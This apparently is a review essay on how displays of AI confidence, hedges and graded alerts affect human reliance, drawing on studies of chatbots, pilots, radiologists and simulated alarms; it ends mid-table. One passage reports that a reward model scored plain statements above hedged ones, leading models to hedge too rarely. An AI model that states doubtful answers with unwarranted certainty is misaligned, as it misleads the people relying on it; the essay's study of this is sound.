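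A range can also describe either the average cost of such repairs or the cost of this particular one. The range for the average is much narrower, so a reader who confuses the two will think the estimate is far more precise than it is. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman reported in 2020 that graphs of uncertainty about an average can mislead readers of scientific results about treatment effects.

A quantile dotplot shows a prediction as dots along a scale, for instance 20 dots that each stand for a 5% chance. If the prediction is of a bill and three dots lie above £6,000, the reviewer can count them to find that the chance of a bill above that amount is 15%. Fernandes and colleagues (2018), whom Markus and colleagues cite, found that dotplots improved people's decisions about public transport.

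*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2024) compared people who saw only an AI's predictions with people who also saw a calibrated estimate of each prediction's uncertainty. In the first of its two online experiments, the people who saw the estimates made better decisions. *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020) tested displays of a model's full distribution of possible outcomes and concluded, more cautiously, that their effect depends on the type of distribution and may also depend on how much the person knows about machine learning and the subject.

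Prabhudesai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Uncertainty*, used quantile dotplots to show lay people how uncertain an AI was about the value of a house. The dotplots made people slow down and think more analytically. Markus and colleagues liken this to cognitive forcing, in which designers make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance in earlier experiments, but participants found it tiring and unpleasant.

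The insurance reviewer would benefit from slowing down on doubtful claims, but a dotplot on every claim would slow her down on all forty. The argument for displays depends on her moving time from the safe claims to the doubtful ones. Her main decision is whether to refuse or pay, so there is also no spread of values to plot, and 17 filled dots out of 20 would give her no more information than "85%".

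More detail about uncertainty isn't always better. Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025), in *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, gave 101 health professionals and advanced medical students an AI's diagnoses with no, moderate or high levels of uncertainty information. Both the moderate and high levels gave people a more accurate idea of what the system could do. The high level did not make the system seem any more transparent, and the researchers favour the moderate one. With only about 34 people in each group, their preference is only a reasonable guess about how much to show.

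### Decimals and traffic lights

Markus and colleagues compared two of the simplest formats. They asked 104 people to act as customer service staff for a company that sells Wi-Fi adapters and match each of ten emails to one of eight prepared replies. An AI had apparently ranked the replies by how well they fitted. About half the participants saw a decimal beside each reply, and the others saw a coloured traffic light. The researchers told everyone that the top reply was right 80% of the time. For two of the ten emails, the top reply was wrong and the right one came second.

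| | Top reply (wrong) | Second reply (right) | Correct with decimals | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth email | 0.50, yellow | 0.24, red | 51 of 53 | 43 of 51 |
| Ninth email | 0.57, yellow | 0.43, yellow | 35 of 53 | 45 of 51 |

Participants who saw the lights did worse on one of the AI's errors and better on the other. Markus and colleagues suggest this was because of where the colours changed. On the sixth email, the right reply had a red light, which may have put people off. On the ninth, both replies had yellow lights, so participants had to read them and decide. The decimals still showed one reply ahead, and a third of the people who saw them got the answer wrong.

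A colour scale therefore leaves part of the decision to whoever sets its thresholds. If the insurer's light turned yellow below 80%, claims scored 79% and 55% would look the same to the reviewer, but a claim scored 81% would seem to belong to a different category.

The experiment is too small to show which format is better. Over all ten emails, people were right 92% of the time with decimals and 91% with lights. Everyone saw one of the two displays, so the comparison can't show whether either is better than none. Everyone also saw the emails in the same order, with AI errors on the same two. On the fourth email, where the AI was right, 51 of 53 people answered correctly with decimals but only 41 of 51 did with lights. The researchers say they don't know why, and whatever caused that difference could also have affected answers on the two emails the AI got wrong.

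### What people think "confidence" means

A reviewer can find "85% confidence" easy to read and still misunderstand what it refers to. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Should I Trust This?*, using eight interviews, a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users and an experiment with 5,151 more.

The interviewees were between 16 and 29 years old. They looked at mock-ups of a chatbot that answered questions about a medicine's side effects, with high confidence in one reply and low confidence in the next. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what that meant. Some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between these meanings during a single interview.

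One participant believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer: "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Another used confidence to decide "how much research I should put in myself", which is closer to what designers hope for. An insurance reviewer who believed the system had already checked its answer wouldn't open the plumber's report, and would think she was using the display properly. Eight young people can't show how common this belief is among professional reviewers, but an insurer could easily ask its own staff.

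In the survey, 79% of people said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice, compared with 42% for role-play and games. However, few sought this information. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common ways to verify an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources the chatbot gave.

For the experiment, each participant studied a single screenshot of a chatbot's answer for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. Some people saw no indicator. The others saw one of five:

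- a label that read high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- source icons with a confident or doubtful sentence

Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

Among people who saw some sign of confidence, the average accuracy rating was 3.77 with high confidence and 3.62 with low confidence. It was also 3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones. The researchers had assigned the confidence levels regardless of whether the answers were right, so an arbitrary sign of confidence affected people's ratings as much as correctness did. Both effects were small, at about a sixth of a standard deviation.

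Format mattered even less. Most of the people interviewed preferred percentages to words because percentages seemed more exact, but in the experiment percentages produced the lowest trust. Trust was 0.13 standard deviations lower with percentages than with word labels, and ratings often did not differ from those of people who saw no indicator. Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator had no detectable effect on trust, while trust differed by 1.9 standard deviations between right and wrong answers.

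Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that indicators may have limited impact in practice. But people who already know the answer have little reason to consult a confidence label, and reviewers have to decide before they know it. The relevant ratings for reviewers are therefore those participants gave before learning the answer. Even these may understate the effect of a display, because participants did not have to act on the answer or face the consequences.

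The researchers also suggest that developers should err towards low confidence, since people lost more trust after confident mistakes than after doubtful answers that proved right. This comparison is uneven, because learning that an answer was right generally raised trust whatever the label. In Li, Yang and colleagues' experiment on city photographs, understated confidence reduced people's gains about as much as overstated confidence did.

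### Plain statements and long explanations

Many AI answers give no sign of confidence, and readers draw conclusions from that too. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening words of an AI's reply. Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. When the reply was a plain statement, they relied on it nearly 90% of the time, about as often as when it began with an expression of certainty such as "I'm certain it's". When it began with an expression of doubt, they relied on it only about 10% of the time.

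This is a problem for an insurer that hedges only its most doubtful recommendations, because reviewers will probably read the others as certain. Models may also hedge too rarely because of how companies train them. Zhou and colleagues examined a reward model, a program that scores possible replies during training in place of human raters. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. In the human ratings used to train it, hedges were more common in rejected replies.

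Three further groups of 25 people played 50 rounds of the capitals game, learning after each round whether they had chosen well. The first group saw an AI that always sounded certain about right answers and doubtful about wrong ones, and made the best choice 97% of the time. The second group saw five confident mistakes in the first 20 rounds. They averaged only 86% on the rounds where the wording was accurate, and began to rely more on answers that expressed doubt. The third group saw five right answers worded with needless doubt, but recovered fully and made the best choice in 98% of the later rounds. The groups were small, and no current model can separate right from wrong perfectly in its wording. Still, the experiment suggests that a few confident mistakes early on can make people use a display less well even after it becomes reliable.

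Readers also judge an answer by the length of its rationale. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the chance that an AI's answer to an exam or trivia question was right. When people read the explanations that the models wrote by default, their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' token probabilities. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the information in the token probabilities about which answers were likely to be wrong.

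In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths, each with one of three levels of stated confidence: "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure". As intended, people gave their lowest estimates for "not sure" and their highest for "sure". Length also affected their confidence. A long explanation, typically about 60 to 115 words depending on the model, made people more confident than a short one, and a short one made them more confident than a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". But the longer explanations didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement.

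The participants mostly lacked the knowledge to judge the content, which may be why they relied on length. A senior adjuster would presumably learn more from a long argument about an exclusion clause. But a reviewer who doesn't know the subject well, or is in a hurry, is in much the same position as the participants. A four-step rationale could make her more confident in a refusal without helping her see whether it is right.

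### Better judgement or less acceptance

Hedges can make people accept fewer wrong answers simply by making them accept fewer answers overall. To show that hedges help people tell right answers from wrong ones, researchers have to find that hedges increase scepticism of wrong answers more than of right ones.

Steyvers and colleagues have some evidence that verbal hedges can help people judge whether a model's answer is right. The wording in their second experiment was unrelated to the model's real confidence, so they reanalyzed only the responses where the two happened to match. In this subset, people's estimates of whether the model was right were better calibrated, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, than those of people who had read the default explanations. This is a simulation, because nobody in the experiment used a system whose hedges were reliable. People also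 did not answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges on 404 participants, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, with links to sources. These answers were right on half of the questions. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal hedges, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

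Compared with people who saw no hedges, those who saw first-person hedges had less confidence in the AI's answers, agreed with them less often and got more questions right. The impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. (Marketing researchers have likewise found that "I feel like" persuades people more than "it feels like".)

It may seem odd that random hedges made people more accurate. Some arithmetic helps to explain it. With yes-or-no questions and an AI that is right half the time, a person's expected accuracy is

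½ + ½(R − W)

where R is the share of the AI's right answers that she accepts and W is the share of its wrong answers that she accepts. If the hedges had lowered R and W equally, accuracy would not have changed. It rose, so the gap between R and W must have widened. An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues agrees with this: people relied less on wrong answers, although some over-reliance remained. The hedges could not have told them which answers were wrong, so they must have worked that out from the sources or from what they already knew. A first-person hedge seems to have acted as a nudge to check, in a task where checking paid off.

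The benefit depends on how often the AI is right. For an AI with accuracy p, the person's expected accuracy is

pR + (1 − p)(1 − W)

Suppose hedges lower reviewers' acceptance rate by 15 percentage points for wrong answers and 5 points for right ones. If the AI is right half the time, reviewers' accuracy rises by 5 points. If it is right 90% of the time, their accuracy falls by 3 points, because right answers now outnumber wrong ones nine to one. The better the model, the more it matters that hedges fall mainly on its errors. A reviewer who can escalate a claim instead of reversing the decision would lose less accuracy, but escalation would take up a senior adjuster's time.

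A standing warning expresses uncertainty about every answer at once. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared a brief disclaimer with a set of cards about the risks of using language models, in an experiment with 500 people. Some cards were specific to health questions, and some explained why models make mistakes. The cards lowered people's trust in AI for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, but overall they did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on it. Confidence did rise among participants who knew more about AI. The researchers measured attitudes, so people's decisions could have improved without their noticing.

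### Confident wording in flawed reasoning

The experiments so far measured how people judge an answer. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice errors in the reasoning behind it, and recorded both the errors people caught and the errors they reported where there were none. Each of the 800 participants saw one picture, a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest had one planted flaw: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Half of the verdicts matched the labels in the scenario dataset the researchers used.

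Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system. The last two columns below show d′, calculated from the published percentages.

| Reasoning | Flagged, all verdicts | Flagged, right verdict | Flagged, wrong verdict | d′, right verdict | d′, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
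| Sound | 15.5% | 4% | 27% | – | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% | 1.8 | 1.4 |

People caught more flaws when the verdict was wrong, but they also flagged sound reasoning almost seven times as often, and their d′ was lower. Much of the apparent improvement came from a lower response criterion, which for contradictions fell from 0.8 to −0.2. Many participants seem to have treated a verdict they disliked as evidence of bad reasoning. These values of d′ are rough because each cell of the table had only about 100 people, and the 4% represents about four of them.

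The results suggest that an insurance reviewer who thinks a claim should be paid will readily find fault with the case for refusing it, while one who agrees with the refusal may not notice that it misreads an exclusion. Participants who missed a flaw in the reasoning rated their agreement at 4.1 and their trust at 3.1 on average, almost the same as those who had read sound reasoning (4.2 and 3.2). Participants who spotted a flaw rated their agreement at 3.3 and their trust at 2.0.

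Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning while keeping its content the same and its length about the same. Hedged versions used words like "might" and "perhaps", and confident ones used phrases like "without doubt".

| Tone | Said there was an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

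Tone had a statistically significant effect on flagging but hardly changed agreement or trust. A designer who tested these versions with a trust questionnaire would have concluded that tone made no difference. The gap between hedged and neutral wording is small and could be due to chance, so removing confident phrases may help more than adding hedges.

Park and colleagues' figures don't quite establish their conclusion that a confident tone suppresses the detection of errors. The three percentages average about 46%, whereas participants flagged about 58% of flawed reasoning overall, so the percentages appear to include sound reasoning as well. Confident wording may have made people less willing to object to any reasoning, flawed or sound, which would be a change in criterion. The effect was largest for reasoning with a missing step, which suggests that the tone did cause people to miss some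 real flaws. Determining whether they also became worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound would require a false-alarm rate for each tone.

Missing steps were the hardest flaw to spot, and they were also the most common error in the reasoning that six current models produced for similar scenarios. Readers can find a contradiction or an invented detail in the text on the screen, but nothing marks where a step is missing. Some participants may also have thought the missing step too obvious to state. Hedges help little with this kind of error because a word like "perhaps" can only qualify something the model has written. If the insurer's rationale leaves out that the pipe was inside a wall, hedging its four steps won't point the reviewer to the omission.

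Telling the checker what to look for may work better. Park and colleagues tested this with language models as checkers. When the prompt asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, the checker caught 31% of the missing steps and wrongly flagged 20% of the sound reasoning. With definitions of the three kinds of flaw, it caught 79%, and false alarms stayed at 20%. When told to check specifically for missing premises, it caught 90%, but false alarms rose to 50% and it became worse at finding the other two kinds of flaw. Its d′ for missing steps was about 0.3 with the general question, 1.6 with the definitions and 1.3 with the specific instruction. The human participants were given only the general question, so the experiment doesn't show whether definitions would help them as much.

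## Automation bias and graded warnings before language models

A hedge can't flag a step that a model left out, just as a cockpit warning system gives no signal for problems it fails to detect. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, were measuring what people do when a warning system misses a problem long before language models existed. Some also tested graded warnings much like today's high, medium and low confidence labels.

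### Following the aid and missing what it misses

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier and others, describes an experiment in which 80 students operated a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail but said the gauges and the map were always right.

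The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. On six other occasions it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Missing an event because the aid did not announce it is an omission error, and following a wrong instruction is a commission error.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the instruments on the same screen showed that the instructions were wrong.

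The aid still improved overall accuracy. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it, so an experimenter who looked only at this measure would have missed the new errors.

Excessive trust doesn't seem to explain the result, because students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. The aid was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving instructions, but students estimated about 81% and 82%, respectively. Students who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions.

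In a second experiment, Skitka's group tried several remedies on 144 students. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" beside every instruction affected either kind of error. The result for "Verify" is unsurprising, because a warning on every instruction gives nobody a reason to check one more carefully than another. Students who learned about the two kinds of error beforehand made fewer commission errors (2.59 of six, compared with 3.84 after the usual training), but just as many omission errors.

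Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a display gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of a fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, and afterwards they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

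Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, also tested pilots of highly automated aircraft and found that they tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An insurer therefore learns little by asking its reviewers whether they checked the file. Mosier and colleagues also report that pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

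### Radiologists with more and less experience

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. Its first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
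|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the second kind wrong. Automation bias may not explain all of that drop. As Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, notes, the researchers had no readings without AI for comparison, so the 12 mammograms may have been harder to begin with. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the system was simulated, which makes the figures a poor guide to clinical practice.

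In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans both with and without a commercial AI tool. On half the scans, the tool had marked at least one harmless spot as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). The three least experienced readers rated these spots as certainly clear 19 times out of 30 without the marks, but only 7 times with them. The three most experienced readers did so 19 times out of 30 in both conditions. The tool also raised the least experienced readers' detection of real aneurysms from 69% to 100%, so taking it away from them would do more harm than good on scans like these.

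A number can mislead beginners in the same way. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of breast cases, each with the AI's estimate of the cancer risk as a percentage and a short interpretation. Early-stage residents chose the right next step in 77% of cases when the estimate was in the right range, but in only 45% when it was in the wrong range. Advanced residents' accuracy hardly changed, at 91% and 89%.

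Experience may protect people less when the AI marks nothing than when it shows something an expert can examine and reject, as it did in the last two experiments. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a tool that outlined suspicious regions and scored them from 0 to 100. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report from July 2026, the readers' median sensitivity to the 14 cancers that the tool had missed fell from 71% to 39%.

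They also looked slightly less, making 0.44 fixations per second on those cases instead of 0.47. This drop of about 6% seems too small to account for the missed cancers. Some readers presumably looked at the cancer but either failed to notice it or took the absence of a mark as evidence that it was harmless. A tool or display that only directs people's eyes to the right place would not prevent these misses.

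False marks did less damage, and readers cleared 39% of the normal mammograms that carried them, up from 21% when they read alone. On one normal mammogram, the tool scored three regions at 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers saw something suspicious on it when they read alone, but only two did when they could see the scores. The low scores may have reassured them. All the readers worked alone first and then with the tool, so the order could explain part of each change.

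Directing attention is useful when the marks are right. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tested a similar scored display on mammograms from 150 women and found that radiologists were more accurate with the AI than without it.

### Pilots who could see the aid's confidence change

The most encouraging early test of an uncertainty display was an aviation study by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Fifteen pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other fifteen saw continual updates of its confidence. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, describes the display as showing both the current confidence level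 and how it had changed over time.

Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer ice-related stalls. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice if it wasn't working. Because the other group knew the aid's overall reliability, the difference must have come from information about the particular case. The participants were professionals, and the researchers measured their actions rather than their opinions of the aid.

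The reversals also depended on feedback from the aircraft. A pilot whose first response fails can see it in how the aircraft behaves, and a low confidence reading then suggests that the aid may have caused the failure by misjudging the ice. An insurance reviewer who wrongly refuses a claim sees the file close as usual, so nothing prompts a second look at the score.

Both of McGuirl and Sarter's groups had the aid, so their experiment can't show how pilots would have done without it. In another icing experiment, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display, which reported the icing condition, and nine had a command display, which showed them how to respond. Pilots with either display did better than those without an aid when the information was accurate and worse when it was inaccurate, especially if they had the command display or the type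 of icing was unfamiliar.

The insurer's model gives the reviewer both a command, "Refuse the claim," and a status report, "the plumber's report describes corrosion on a pipe joint," which she can compare with the document. If reviewers respond as the pilots did, a wrong command will do more harm than a wrong status report, perhaps because the reviewer is more likely to skip the comparison. The size of that difference is uncertain because there were nine pilots in each group.

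### Alarms that are usually false

The positive predictive value of an alarm is the share of its alerts that point to a real problem. Designers often make alarms go off on slight evidence, because a missed problem usually does more harm than a false alert. If real problems are also rare, most alerts are false, and people start to respond slowly or not at all. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

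Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied how people respond to alarms in a simulated chemical plant. Students did arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. When a red light came on, they had five seconds to send the container back for rework or let it pass, and they could not check whether the alarm was right. In the first experiment, 56 students worked with alarms whose predictive value ranged from 10% to 90%.

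By the second half of the session, students responded to almost all alarms when at least 70% of them were correct, but to only about 16% when 10% were correct. Of the 35 students whose alarms were correct half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. This was often sensible because students lost as many points for a needless repair as for a missed fault, so an alarm that was usually false was not worth acting on.

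### Splitting one alarm into stages

A likelihood alarm replaces the single alert with graded stages, such as a red light for a probable fault and a yellow one for a possible fault. It is meant to get people to act on the red lights and save effort on the yellow ones. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested this in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), using the same simulated plant and 44 students, who again had to decide without any other information.

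Every version of the alarm flagged 68 of 100 containers. The simple version showed a red light for all 68, with a predictive value of 0.43. The three-stage version showed red for 16 of the 68 (predictive value 0.88), yellow for the other 52 (0.29), and green for the unflagged containers. Students with the simple alarm repaired 38 of the 68. Those with the three-stage alarm repaired all 16 containers with a red light, but only 12 of the 52 with a yellow one.

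The predictive values make it possible to work out what these responses achieved. If a stage gives n alerts with predictive value p, and people act on r of them without knowing which are real, then on average

needless repairs = r(1 − p)

faults ignored = (n − r)p

The figures below are totals across the stages. The last row is for a four-stage alarm that the researchers also tested. Students acted on all 16 of its red lights (predictive value 0.88), 12 of its 18 amber lights (0.50) and 1 of its 34 yellow lights (0.18).

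| Alarm | Containers repaired | Needless repairs | Faults ignored | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 38 | 22 | 13 | 35 |
| Three-stage | 28 | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Four-stage | 29 | 9 | 9 | 18 |

The three-stage alarm cut needless repairs by about half compared with the simple alarm, but hardly changed the number of faults students ignored. About 29 of the 68 flagged containers were faulty, 14 with a red light and 15 with a yellow one. Students with the simple alarm acted on 56% of all alerts, so they would have repaired about 8 faulty containers in each group. Students with the three-stage alarm repaired all 14 faulty containers with a red light, six more, but only three or four of those with a yellow light, about five fewer. Needless repairs fell because 37 of the 39 sound containers also had yellow lights, and students mostly left those alone.

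The students' actual errors followed this pattern. Wiczorek and colleagues found significantly fewer needless repairs with both graded alarms than with the simple one, and no significant difference in missed faults. They also describe an earlier experiment with the same predictive values, in which people responded to about 70% of the simple alarms, 99% of the red lights and 31% of the yellow ones. By the same arithmetic, those participants dealt with 70% of the flagged faults when using the simple alarm and about 64% when using the graded one, so the extra information probably made them miss more.

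It was reasonable for the students to neglect the yellow lights. Acting on all of them would have meant 37 needless repairs to fix 15 faults, and the two errors carried the same penalty. Acting on every yellow light would have made sense only if a missed fault were at least about two and a half times as bad as a needless repair. An insurance reviewer faces the same choice when a recommendation is marked "medium confidence". If her manager counts closed files and nobody counts wrongful refusals, she has good reason to accept most of these recommendations, even if they contain half of the model's errors.

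### Whether more stages help

Students with a four-stage alarm made the fewest errors, but they seem to have used it as if it had only two stages. They acted on most of the red and amber lights and ignored nearly all the yellow ones, treating yellow like green. Wiczorek and colleagues therefore suspected that a simple alarm with a higher threshold would have worked just as well.

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, compared three-stage and four-stage alarms with two simple ones, one sensitive and one that required stronger evidence to go off. Only the four-stage alarm and the stricter simple alarm improved on the sensitive one in how well person and machine together told faulty containers from sound ones. People missed the fewest faults with the stricter simple alarm, even though that alarm itself missed more faults than any of the others.

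The earlier figures show how this can happen. Suppose an alarm went off only for the 34 containers with red or amber lights. About 23 of those were faulty, so the alarm's predictive value would be 0.68, close to the level at which the students in Manzey's first experiment acted on almost every alarm. If people acted on all 34, the only extra faults they would miss are the six that used to have yellow lights, compared with the nine they ignored with the four-stage alarm. A stricter alarm goes off for fewer faults, but people can still catch more of them overall because they are more likely to act when it does.

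Graded alerts don't always help. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), had student pilots use a joystick to keep a drifting cursor inside a fixed rectangle while they watched a traffic display for aircraft that would pass too close. In two experiments with 12 pilots each, a three-level alert was no better than a two-level one. With the three-level alert, pilots controlled the cursor less accurately in the first experiment, and in the second they became worse at spotting these aircraft when the cursor was hard to control. The middle level meant "maybe", and about half of those alerts were real. These pilots could see the traffic for themselves, so a "maybe" gave them little more than a reason to look, and looking took time away from controlling the cursor.

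### When people can check for themselves

A person who reviews rationales can usually look at the evidence, as those pilots could and the students in the first plant experiments could not. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 students check each container, which took about eight seconds and always gave the right answer. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only one alarm in ten was real, students checked nearly all the alarms and made the right decision on 98% of them. When seven in ten were real, they were right on only 82%, because they more often acted without checking.

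Checking reduced the amount of work students completed. Among students whose alarms were right half the time or less, those who could check completed an average of 61 supply orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Students behaved much the same in a third experiment, which lengthened the check to about 14 seconds. But in a fourth, which added another task, workload did affect how people responded. An insurance reviewer with forty claims to review is likely to be busier than the students, and comparing a rationale with a policy takes minutes rather than seconds. Her check can also fail, as programmers' checks often did in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

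The students also knew how reliable each light was. During a practice round of 100 containers, they heard a sound after every wrong decision, and the researchers then told them the true predictive values. They got no feedback in the main test but hardly needed it, because the error rates stayed the same. Few reviewers of language models have had such training, and the error rate for a label such as "medium" may never have been measured.

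Even a measured error rate can go out of date when the model changes. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 rationales received low scores from a good scoring method, and 14 of those were flawed, a predictive value of 47%. Suppose a new version of the model produces only 5 flawed rationales in 100, and its scores separate flawed from sound equally well. It still gives low scores to 70% of the flawed rationales and 20% of the sound ones, or about 3.5 and 19, so only about one in six low-scored rationales is flawed. A reviewer who still expects a flaw in every second low-scored rationale will object too readily at first, and may then start to ignore the label. Her employer could prevent this by remeasuring the error rate at each score level after every update and telling her the results.

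## Uncertainty shown on the whole answer, on each step or on each word

Each light in the simulated plant stood for one container, which was either faulty or sound. A rationale can be right in some parts and wrong in others, so a designer also has to decide what each score should cover. Scores on single steps or words might help the reviewer find a problem, whereas a low score on the whole recommendation only alerts her to it.

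### What one score hides

The insurer's rationale had four independent steps, each 95% likely to be correct, so it had an 81% chance of containing no error. With ten such steps, the chance would fall to about 60%, even though no single step would look doubtful.

An overall score of 60% could come from ten independent steps that are each 95% likely to be right, or from nine certain steps and one doubtful one. If only one step is doubtful, the reviewer can open one document and confirm it. If all ten are at 95%, confirming one raises the chance that they are all right only from 60% to 63%. The reviewer needs to know which case she has, but she can't work that out from the overall score alone.

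The 60% itself is shaky, because errors in reasoning are rarely independent. If step i has a chance pᵢ of being right and nobody knows how the errors are related, the chance that every step is right can lie anywhere between

1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ) and the smallest pᵢ

If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is between 50% and 95%. It is 95% if the errors always occur together, as when the model misreads the policy at the start and repeats the mistake in every later step, and 50% if no two errors ever occur together.

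*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes how errors spread. In one subtraction problem, a model "borrowed" from the thousands column but forgot to reduce the digit there. It then got impossible digits such as 10 and revised its earlier work several times. In a question about baseball, a model said "I'm not sure" when recalling some statistics, but later treated them as established without new evidence. A reviewer who saw only the later step would not have known about the earlier doubt.

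A wrong step also doesn't always make the answer wrong, since a model may correct itself or never use the faulty step. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had one model check another's reasoning about spatial puzzles for errors. It found at least one error in 80% of the responses, while *HoT* lists 62% of the answers as correct. If both figures describe the same responses, at least 42% of them contained an error but reached the right answer. Step scores therefore can't simply be multiplied to give a score for the answer, and a reviewer who rejects every recommendation with a flawed step will reject some good ones.

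### Three levels of detail compared

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* compared all three levels in one experiment. The researchers gave 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, each with an answer, reasons and links from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Four of the answers were wrong. Nearly all the participants had a degree, and none worked in medicine. They could open the links or use a search panel before deciding.

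Everyone read the same text, but each group of 48 saw a different display. One group saw no uncertainty, and another saw a bar showing the whole answer's uncertainty. A third saw a diagram that connected the central claim to the arguments for and against it, with a percentage on each. The last group saw the text with uncertain words shaded red. They could point at a word to see its exact score and move a slider to change how many words stood out.

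| Uncertainty shown on | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Agreed overall | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
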